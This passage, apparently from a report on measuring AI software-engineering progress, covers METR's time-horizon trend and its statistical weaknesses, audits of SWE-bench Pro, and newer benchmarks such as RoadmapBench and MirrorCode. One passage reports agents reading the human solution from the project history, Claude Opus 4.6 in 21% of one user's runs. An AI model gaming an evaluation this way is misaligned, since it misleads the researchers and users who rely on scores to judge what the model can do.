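METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but none at 99%, although anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would probably care more about the 99% figure. For the model in the example with β = 1, the 99% horizon would be about seven minutes. To measure it, METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the other two, because those two have grown at similar rates to each other.

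### The trend from 2019 to 2025

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. They found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 212 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon was roughly a fifth as long (15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) but doubled at almost the same rate.

The method depends on AI models failing more often on tasks that take people longer, and on the whole they did. The average success rate on a task had a correlation of −0.91 with the logarithm of its human time. The results of two AI models typically had a correlation of 0.73, so human time was a better predictor of which tasks a model would pass than another model's results were.

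Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon. Tasks that take people the same time differ widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite that happens to include hard ones will shorten every model's horizon. If it halves them all, the doubling time stays the same.

METR also tried the method on SWE-bench Verified, using time estimates from OpenAI's reviewers instead of measured times. The horizon again grew exponentially but doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. METR attributed the difference to the estimates. The reviewers had underestimated the time needed for the easiest tasks by the largest factor, at least for contractors who did not know the code. The weaker models mostly passed easy tasks, so their horizons came out too short and the later rise looked too steep. Errors in task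 times can therefore distort even the trend if they affect short and long tasks differently.

In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) also points out that the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models' horizons fell in 2025. A model that happened to be good at a few of those tasks could have appeared considerably higher on the chart.

### Longer tasks in Time Horizon 1.1

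In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, as *Time Horizon 1.1* describes. It added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks, dropped 15 tasks, and revised the definition or the human time of 53 others. Many of the tasks it changed or dropped had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

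The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. On the first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times that. On the new suite, its estimated horizon was 320 minutes, and the upper end was 2.3 times that.

However, most of the new long tasks had no measured time. METR had human results for 6 of the 14 long tasks in the first suite and 5 of the 31 in the second. Those are also the numbers of RE-Bench tasks with human results in each suite. If they are the same tasks, METR fixed every "measured" length of eight hours or more in advance, and nobody has a timed record of a person finishing a task that long at their own pace.

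Cost is one reason. Nguyen and Fithian say that people usually make about four attempts at each task. For a 40-hour task, that is about 160 hours of skilled work. People also failed almost half of their attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the first suite.

The new tasks also changed the trend:

| Models counted | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
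| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row looks steady partly because METR reused the old results for the three earliest models. Growth since 2023 is faster on the new suite because it lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, though neither model had changed. METR had also moved its tests to different software but found that this had little effect. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

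The starting date affects the estimated growth rate even more than the choice of suite does. Doubling every 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, while doubling every 89 days means about 17 times. The faster rate comes from two years of models, a period of unusually quick progress, so it is a riskier basis for a forecast.

### The ceiling of spring 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was almost too capable for the new suite to measure. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra also counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four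 reliably.

In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By early March, that forecast already seemed much too low. Cotra says the 12-hour figure was very uncertain. But the count of solved tasks doesn't depend on fitting a curve, and it shows that the suite had too few tasks left for the next models to fail.

With so few failures, the results became sensitive to how METR fitted the curve. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March. METR had penalised steep slopes, a common way to keep a fitted curve from following noise in the data, and this made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its 50% point lies near or beyond the longest of them, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut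 the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

To test this sensitivity, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were strictly better. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve much steeper, so it dropped to 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. When METR tried other reasonable kinds of curve on recent models, the 50% horizon dropped by as much as 35% and the 80% horizon rose by as much as 100%.

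METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) traces the problem to the original tasks, most of which took contractors eight hours or less. None was longer than about 30 hours, so the right-hand end of the curve was largely guesswork for any model with a horizon near that length. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. From then on, the chart could show that a model's horizon was above 16 hours but gave little idea of how far above.

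### The longer suite of November 2026

METR needed longer tasks, and in November 2026 it reported results from a new suite, TH2. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present these results as evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. They add in the second half of the title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

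In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays the main results from the news site The Information. The suite adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the first suite. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but no model met the standard on work that requires judgement. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

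A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means roughly tenfold growth a year. It falls between the 131 and 89 days that METR found with Time Horizon 1.1. It also fits the result for Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, seven months at this pace would give about 46 hours, a little more than a working week. The agreement is encouraging but only rough, because the two figures come from different suites and the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain.

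Kwa and colleagues extended their original trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and expected AI to reach it between late 2028 and early 2031. At the newer rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 167 in about seven and a half months, reaching a working month around the middle of 2027. This extrapolation assumes that month-long tasks differ from week-long ones in the same way that week-long tasks differ from day-long ones.

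### Errors in the task times

METR measured how much times vary across repeated human attempts at the same task, and how close its researchers' estimates came to later measurements. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours or 64.

Such errors do not fully cancel out. Few tasks in the suite are actually very long, so those with the longest listed times probably include many shorter ones that METR overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. As a crude check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as taking exactly eight. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so extreme overestimates of a few long tasks cannot explain the results.

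In a more elaborate check, METR added extra random errors to the task times, measured how much the horizon rose as the errors grew, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no errors. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain, and METR says the true reduction for the strongest models could be anything from nothing to 60%.

The choice of tasks can have just as large an effect. About 15% of the suite is public, including all of RE-Bench, and Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four of the RE-Bench tasks. Without the public tasks, the model's time horizon falls by 40%. METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can matter. Memorised answers could also explain it, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar tasks,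 which involve making a program faster or a model better.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a pass | About 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in the task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out the public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 h 20 min |

All the alternatives are lower than the headline figure, but even the lowest is just inside the interval that Cotra reported, so METR's stated uncertainty was about the right size. "About 12 hours" was a poor summary of that interval. Saying that Opus 4.6 could probably do half of the tasks that take somewhere between half a day and several days keeps most of the information.

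METR counts only successful human attempts, which can make its task times too short. If two of four engineers finish a task in five hours and the other two give up after ten, METR records five hours, although a typical engineer would need longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. METR had listed this among the changes it considered reasonable but had not yet made. However, METR thinks its task times are probably too long for experts, because the people it hires lack the background knowledge they would have in their own jobs.

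ErnestScribbler's main finding is that the doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would move the trend about four months earlier or later. This is a serious problem for judging what a particular model can do today, but a minor one for a forecast several years ahead.

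The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. The listed times for those tasks would then be too short for the average professional. As a result, the chart would understate the horizons of the newest models, and real growth would be faster than it shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would show whether this happened.

### Whether each doubling is equally hard

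METR's formula is based on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty for an AI as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data from 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from the pattern of passes and failures, and fitted a flexible curve to the relationship between difficulty and human time.

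Nguyen and Fithian found that the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere, so AI models find a half-hour task in this suite hardly any harder than a two-minute one. A model whose horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30 therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps look the same on METR's chart. To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to some families of tasks and used them to predict the results on others. Their predictions were better than those of METR's formula on all 12 measures.

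The correction mostly affects models from the time of GPT-4, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. It makes almost no difference for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also plotted each model's general ability, estimated from its passes and failures, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart. This supports the view that METR is tracking something real about AI's ability at software tasks, though its conversion of that ability into hours of human work is less certain.

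METR calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for AI, and considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results. It applies the horizons mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In one METR study, on questions about videos, the time a person needed predicted AI success poorly.

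The flat stretch matters mainly as a warning about tasks of days and weeks. Nobody designed it into the suite, and METR's usual checks had not revealed it. Nguyen and Fithian, writing shortly before METR reported on its longer suite, see no reason to assume the straight line continues past 30 hours. If the curve flattens again there, a model that can do a week's work might need only a little improvement to do a month's. If it steepens, the horizon could stall while models continue to improve.

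## Larger changes to existing code

Lines of code are much easier to count than hours of human work. From 2025 on, several teams made coding benchmarks harder by choosing bigger changes to existing projects. The typical reference solution grew from about 15 lines in SWE-bench to about 3,700 in a benchmark of whole version upgrades. Agents fail more often on the larger changes within a benchmark, but size is a poor guide to which of two benchmarks is harder.

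### How Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, wanted tasks closer to industrial work than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 reference solutions change only one or two lines. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, and released the benchmark in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and the average reference solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. The tasks fall into three sets:

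| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Scale AI keeps them secret, to check later for overfitting to the public set |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private repositories bought from startups | Scale AI publishes only the scores |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but the deterrent is only legal, since the code is public.

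Candidate tasks came from consecutive versions in each project's history where the later one fixed a bug or added a feature. Engineers got each project running in a container, an isolated environment with all the software it needs. They ran the tests several times to remove unstable ones, and reviewers dropped tests that were too broad or irrelevant.

Project histories rarely explain a change well enough for an outsider to repeat it. One programmer described a change only as "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)", which Scale AI's writers expanded into a full bug report. They also gave each task a list of requirements based on the hidden tests. Where necessary, they included the names of the functions the tests call, to prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified.

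One task comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every book. The site takes book data from Amazon and a database called ISBNdb, and the agent has to add Google Books as a fallback. The requirements include details nobody could guess, such as the web address to call. They also cover awkward cases. For example, if Google returns several matches for one book number, the program must log a warning and save nothing. Another list gives the name, file, input and output of each new function, such as `fetch_google_book`.

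Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) uses this task as an example of over-specified instructions, which it says contain 6,008 characters and about 39 names from the code. Snorkel AI has a rival benchmark to promote, but the criticism is fair, since most of the real requests that Kim and colleagues studied were far less detailed.

With only the problem statement and none of the extra detail, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions with unexpected names or behaviour. Some of it probably also comes from losing the requirements, which tell an agent much of what to build, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

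### First scores and the limits on each run

GPT-5's 25.9% was the best result in runs limited to 50 steps and $2 per task. On the commercial set, the best score was 17.8%, by Claude Opus 4.1. Scale AI then repeated the public tests with up to 250 steps and no cost limit:

| Model | 50 steps and $2 | 250 steps, no cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 25.9% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% |
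| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not reported | 43.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4's score more than doubled without any change to the model, so much of the apparent difficulty in the first results came from stopping the agents too early. The often-quoted contrast between about 23% on SWE-bench Pro and over 70% on SWE-bench Verified therefore overstates how much harder the new tasks were.

### Whether the tasks take days

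Deng and colleagues write that the tasks in SWE-bench Pro "may require hours to days for a professional software engineer" but report no timings. In the SWE-bench Verified data from Brand and Denain, fixes that engineers estimated would take one to four hours changed 50 lines on average. If time rises in proportion to lines changed, the average SWE-bench Pro task would take roughly two to nine hours.

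That supports "hours", or at most about a working day. By the same rule, a change of 500 lines would take 10 to 40 hours, which can reasonably be called "days". Only about 20 to 30 of the 731 public tasks are that large.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Engineers new to a project would be slower, as METR found with its contractors. But the requirements also settle many design questions that programmers normally have to work out, which can take longer than writing the code. Until someone times engineers on these tasks, the evidence supports describing SWE-bench Pro as mostly hours-long work with a small share of multi-day tasks.

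### Scores in late 2026

There are two kinds of SWE-bench Pro score, and the highest scores of each kind differ by 28 points. Scale AI runs models itself and publishes the results on a leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. In October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest score on the public set, 61.5% (±3.1 points), followed by GPT-5.4 with 59.1%.

AI companies also report scores from their own scaffolds. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, reproduces a list of these scores from the tracking site llm-stats. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the list with 89.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 81.3% and Claude Fable 5 with 80.0%.

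Morph attributes the gap mostly to the companies' scaffolds, which it thinks are better at finding relevant code and using tools. The models that appear on both lists suggest that this is only part of the explanation:

| Model | Scale AI's run | Company-reported score | Scale AI's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 41.0% | 56.4% | SWE-agent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 54.2% | mini-SWE-agent |
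| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 57.7% | mini-SWE-agent |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 61.5% | mini-SWE-agent |

GPT-5.2 Codex scored 15 points lower in Scale AI's run, which used the older SWE-agent. For the three models that Scale AI ran with the newer mini-SWE-agent, the scores differ by at most 8 points, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better in Scale AI's run. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the identical scores for Muse Spark 1.1 may both come from the same run. Still, most of the 28 points probably reflect better models, since Scale AI's list doesn't include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.

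Scale AI's own results are not fully comparable with one another either. Its top five entries use mini-SWE-agent and the rest use SWE-agent, and some older entries still have the 50-step limit.

Some agents also found the human solution in the project history, which the containers included in full. SWE-agent hid the history folder from agents, but mini-SWE-agent did not. According to Morph, one user ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 tasks and found that it had looked up the fix in 21% of them. The maintainers closed the report in March 2026. Scale AI hasn't said which version of the scaffold produced its leading scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the copying inflated them.

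Muse Spark 1.1 also had the highest score on the commercial set in September, at 51.5%. Agents cannot have memorised the code in that set from the public internet, so the score is good evidence that they can make changes of this size in unfamiliar projects.

### OpenAI's second audit

After recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI audited its 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and together judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

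Some tests checked for details that the instructions left out, while others were so lenient that incomplete work could pass. A few instructions contradicted the tests. Morph describes a reported case from Navidrome, a music server, where the written requirement is to return an empty value but the official test requires "1", so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

These faults make high scores hard to interpret. OpenAI reports a best result of 80.3% on the public set, or about 587 tasks. Its AI-assisted review left only 531 sound tasks, plus about 30 with lenient tests. To reach the best score, even a model that passed all of these would have had to pass about 26 tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions. It might have guessed what the tests required, remembered the original code or found it in the project history. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too strict about some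 tasks.

OpenAI also says that scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The lower figure comes from the early runs, which were limited to 50 steps and $2, and the higher one exceeds every score on Scale AI's list, so the two must come from different set-ups. From the 43.6% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored with looser limits, the rise is about 37 points instead of 57, which is still very fast.

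In September 2026, Scale AI released a second version with 642 public tasks. Agents now work offline, and their solutions are scored in a fresh container. Scale AI removed only 89 tasks, far fewer than OpenAI had called broken, so it must have repaired the others or disagreed that they were broken. It reports that every task's reference solution passes the tests. This shows that each task can be solved, but not that the tests accept every correct solution.

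### DeepSWE and its audit of SWE-bench Pro

Datacurve made a similar criticism of SWE-bench Pro in May 2026, when it launched its own benchmark, DeepSWE. It audited the SWE-bench Pro tests and found 8% false positives (wrong solutions that passed) and 25% false negatives (correct solutions that failed). Morph adds these figures together and claims that about a third of runs get the wrong mark. If the 8% is a share of wrong solutions and the 25% a share of correct ones, adding them is a mistake, and the share of runs with the wrong mark would be between 8% and 25%.

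Datacurve has a commercial interest in the result because it builds training data for coding models (AI Engineer, 2026) and competes with Scale AI to sell data to AI developers. Datacurve also describes SWE-bench Pro as a set of "single-file changes", although Deng and colleagues count 4.1 files per task. But OpenAI's engineers independently found that many of the tests were unfair, so the broader criticism does not depend on Datacurve.

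DeepSWE's 113 tasks cover 91 repositories in five programming languages. The reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro by Datacurve's count. Datacurve's programmers never submitted their solutions to the projects, so agents can't find them in the public history. According to Epoch AI, the tests check what a program does and let the agent choose how to write it. Every model uses the same scaffold and attempts the full set four times, without internet access.

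Other benchmark makers now also check that their tests score solutions correctly. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks written by working engineers, with a median request of 148 words and a median solution of 471 lines. For nearly half the tasks, the engineers also wrote alternative, lazy or deliberately deceptive solutions and checked that the scoring program classified each one correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 67.3%, but this includes partial credit, so it is not comparable with a solve rate. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs.

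### Whole version upgrades

A new version of a program usually combines many changes. *SWE-EVO* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) turned 48 version upgrades of seven Python projects into tasks. The agent receives the code of the old version and the release notes for the new one, and must make the changes the notes describe. On average, the human programmers changed 611 lines in 21 files per upgrade, and 874 tests check the agent's work.

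GPT-5 solved 21% of these tasks, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified. It was given the release notes and the text of the pull requests and issues they mention. With the release notes alone, it solved 17%, but the set is so small that the difference is only two tasks (8 instead of 10). More than half of the tasks come from one project, the data-management tool DVC, so generalising from the result is risky.

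Pham and colleagues also used an AI model to classify the failures. It attributed over 60% of GPT-5's failures to misreading or ignoring the release notes. Incomplete notes may have caused some of these failures. Programmers write release notes to tell users what is new, and often omit details that the tests check.

In *RoadmapBench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by writing detailed instructions for each upgrade. They built 115 tasks from 17 projects in five languages, with a median reference solution of about 3,700 lines in 51 files. Each task has 3 to 12 separate targets, usually about five. Of the 13 models they tested in spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks (39.1%) and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro solved the fewest (5.2%).

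### From Optuna's release notes to a score

Optuna is a Python program that searches for good settings for other software, such as the learning rate of a machine-learning model. One RoadmapBench task covers Optuna's upgrade from version 3.6 to 4.0, for which the human programmers changed 7,794 lines in 164 files.

Xu and colleagues chose projects whose release notes explain new features in prose. They matched the notes to the differences between the two versions of the code and kept changes that a user could observe and a test could check. For Optuna, this produced five targets:

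1. Finish the functions that store and retrieve files produced during a search.
2. Move a storage system to a new location and rename its parts, while keeping the old names working.
3. Make Optuna respect the user's constraints when it reports the best result.
4. Add two components that help decide when further searching is pointless.
5. Add a function that reports whether a search has tried every combination.

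Target 3 fixes a practical problem. Suppose a user wants the most accurate model that fits in a phone's memory. Optuna records a constraint value for each trial, and a value above zero means that the model is too big. The following trials are invented:

| Trial | Error rate | Constraint value | Fits in memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2 | No |
| B | 12% | −1 | Yes |
| C | 15% | −3 | Yes |

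Optuna 3.6 reports trial A as the best because it has the lowest error rate. After the upgrade, Optuna must report trial B, or raise an error if no trial meets the constraints. The instructions specify this behaviour and the name of a helper function, but the agent must find the relevant code and write the change.

The agent works on the old code for up to two hours, with all later versions removed from the history. It may still reproduce the new version from its training data, because Optuna 4.0 has been public since 2024. To reduce this risk, Xu and colleagues left the project's name out of the instructions, but it appears in the names of modules such as `optuna.artifacts`.

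Each target has its own tests and a weight that reflects its complexity. The score for the task is

s = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where *k* is the number of targets, *w* is a target's weight, and *r* is 1 if the agent passes its tests and 0 if it does not. Suppose the five weights are 0.25, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05, and the agent fails only target 4. Its score is 0.7, but the task counts as unsolved because a solved task requires all five.

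Partial success of this kind is common. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average score of 0.69 and passed about 70% of individual targets. If its passes were spread at random, it would complete every target in a five-target task only 17% of the time. But it solved 39% of the tasks, so its passes must be concentrated in some upgrades. The all-or-nothing rule still makes the models look further from success than their results on individual targets do.

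Xu and colleagues describe an upgrade as months of coordinated work. The 164 days between the two Optuna releases are calendar time, which includes the time maintainers spent deciding what to build and reviewing one another's work. The agent receives most of those decisions in its instructions. The targets are also largely independent, since an agent can write the function for target 5 without touching the file storage in target 1. Under METR's rule for independent parts, the task's length would therefore be much shorter than the combined length of its targets.

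The quality checks also changed the scores. Xu and colleagues had to repair 45 of the 115 tasks, often several times. After the repairs, Claude Opus 4.6's solve rate rose from 19.1% to 30.4%, while the weaker Kimi K2.5's rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%. The repairs helped the stronger model more because it could do the work once the instructions and tests were sound. The time limit seems to have mattered little, since agents that gave up or ran out of time or money account for only 4% of the failed targets.

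### Size and price as guides to difficulty

On RoadmapBench, solve rates fell as the number of files in a change grew, from 48% to 19% for the Claude model and from 43% to 8% for Gemini. Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern in SWE-EVO, where tasks combined an average of 1.7 pull requests in the group that agents solved most often and 14.8 in the group that no agent solved.

But difficulty also depends on the kind of work. Averaged over the models, agents passed 64% of the RoadmapBench targets that were bug fixes and only 36% of those that required a new component. Line counts can also include automatically generated code, which makes a change longer but takes little thought to produce. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on user-interface projects, where it solved 9 of 14 upgrades, although 11 of the 14 came from two projects with median changes of 6,575 and 20,339 lines. It solved only 31% of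 the upgrades to machine-learning and data projects, where the changes were mostly smaller.

Comparing scores across benchmarks is an even less reliable way to judge the effect of size. DeepSWE's solutions are about six times as long as SWE-bench Pro's, yet one model solved 83.8% of 89 DeepSWE tasks in the November experiment on leaked benchmarks. GPT-5 solved only 21% of the tasks in SWE-EVO, where solutions are slightly shorter than DeepSWE's. But GPT-5 is much older than the model tested on DeepSWE, and SWE-EVO's instructions are less precise, so the scores are weak evidence about the effect of size.

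Even two versions of one benchmark can be hard to compare. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the average reference solution has 89% more lines than in version 1.1, and Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. Cognition also made the grading stricter, so the fall can't be attributed to size alone.

The number of repositories in a benchmark measures its variety. A model that is especially good at Django code has an advantage on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE mostly removes that advantage by spreading its 113 tasks over 91 repositories, but this doesn't make any single task longer or more complicated.

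AI models' success rate did not track the price of the job in SWE-Lancer, a set of 1,488 freelance software jobs that OpenAI researchers released in February 2025. The jobs were worth $1 million in total and ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. The people who set a price have a reason to consider the whole job, but they may also pay well because the job is urgent or because few freelancers want it, and neither makes the code harder for an AI to write.

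## Building whole programs and products

An agent that builds a whole program starts with an empty folder and has to choose the file layout, data formats and coding style itself, whereas an agent that changes an existing project inherits most of the design. The best agents of 2026 can rebuild programs that would probably take an engineer weeks, at least when they can check each detail against a working original. They have done much worse at cloning large products within a few hours.

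Early decisions matter more in a new program than in a bug fix, where somebody else has already made them. Suppose an agent writes a budgeting program and stores every amount in whole dollars. When it later adds a command to split a restaurant bill, it needs cents and has to change every function that reads or writes an amount.

Whole programs are also scored differently. Tests for a patch often call functions inside the project by name, as with `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified. A program built from scratch has no agreed internal names, so the tests usually run it from outside, by running commands or sending web requests, and check the results. The agent can then organise its code however it likes, but somebody has to specify how the whole program should behave. Some benchmark makers write a description, while others give the agent a working copy of the original or ask for a clone of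 a product with public documentation.

### What MirrorCode gives the agent and what it withholds

Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode in June 2026. Its 25 tasks each ask for a copy of an existing command-line program, the kind that people run by typing a command and that prints its results as text. The programs include small Unix utilities, compression tools, cryptography software and interpreters for programming languages. As Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* explains, the aim is to find the largest software project that AI can complete on its own. A task runs as follows:

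1. The agent receives the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It may try any input on this copy, as often as it likes.
2. It has no source code, no internet access and no third-party libraries. It has to write its version in a given programming language, one of six in the benchmark.
3. While it works, it can ask at any time how its code does on the visible tests.
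4. When it submits, the scoring program moves the new code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. It then runs all the tests, including the hidden ones, which make up 34% of the total on average.
5. Everything the new program prints, error messages included, must match the original's output exactly. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and a single mismatch means the task counts as unsolved.

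Hidden tests prevent an agent from storing the expected answers in a table and looking them up. Moving the code to another environment prevents the agent from submitting a thin wrapper that calls the original program.

The working copy removes nearly all vagueness from the task. If the documentation doesn't explain what happens when a file is empty, the agent can run the working copy on an empty file to find out. Programmers rarely have such a complete guide to what they should build. Relying on a working copy also restricts the benchmark to programs that give one correct output for each input, which excludes most software with a graphical interface.

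Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's lead developer, wanted a kind of task that could grow almost without limit. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Adamczewski describes a range from ten-line utilities to, in principle, the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. Adamczewski had expected the benchmark to be very hard for AI, but by the time it was released, models had already mastered many of the tasks from the early part of the project.

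### Rebuilding gotree

The best-known MirrorCode result concerns gotree, a program biologists use to edit phylogenetic trees, which show how species or genes descend from common ancestors. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands.

An invented example gives an idea of the work. Biologists often store a tree as a line of text such as

`((human:6,chimp:6):2,gorilla:8);`

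where brackets group the closest relatives and the numbers give the lengths of the branches. Suppose a user asks a program to remove the gorilla. One reasonable answer is `(human:6,chimp:6);`. Another keeps the branch of length 2 that led to the pair, and a third prints 6.0 instead of 6. A biologist could work with any of them, but only the one that the original prints will pass. The agent can settle the question by running the original on this tree. Then it has to do the same for the other commands, their options and the ways in which each can go wrong.

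Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours at a cost of $251. The best AI versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests. The failed test covers an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates, so the task is unsolved by MirrorCode's own rule. Epoch AI still calls these versions near-perfect and presents gotree as a program that AI can rebuild.

Near misses are common because a program must pass every test to succeed. If a program had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,001 tests, and the tests were independent, it would pass all of them only 14% of the time. Real failures come in clusters because one misunderstanding can make thirty tests fail, so the true odds are different.

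More than one model has rebuilt gotree. In April, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 453*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had also done it. In June, Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each did it in several programming languages, at $100 to $400 a time, according to the MirrorCode paper, as quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026).

### Two to seventeen weeks of human work

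In its April announcement, Epoch AI guessed that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. Adamczewski says the human times for MirrorCode are guesses with no data behind them.

The two ends of the range imply very different ways of working. At 40 hours a week, an engineer who finishes 16,000 lines in two weeks writes 200 lines an hour, which is possible only with a clear plan and few surprises. One who takes 17 weeks averages 24 lines an hour, which is closer to the pace of someone who has to learn what phylogenetic trees are, explore 40 commands and track down hundreds of small differences in the output. A skilled engineer might also need far fewer lines than the original has. Nobody knows which pace is more realistic, because people are seldom asked to reproduce a program's output character by character.

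The range may be too narrow. Its geometric midpoint is about six weeks, and each end is within a factor of three of that. A fifth of METR's estimates were off by more than a factor of four, and most of those tasks took hours, not weeks. With an error of that size, gotree could take anywhere from a week and a half to more than five months.

Even so, the difference in cost is too large for the uncertainty to matter. The table assumes that an engineer costs $100 an hour.

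| Human time | Hours | Cost at $100 an hour | Compared with the $251 run |
|---|---|---|---|
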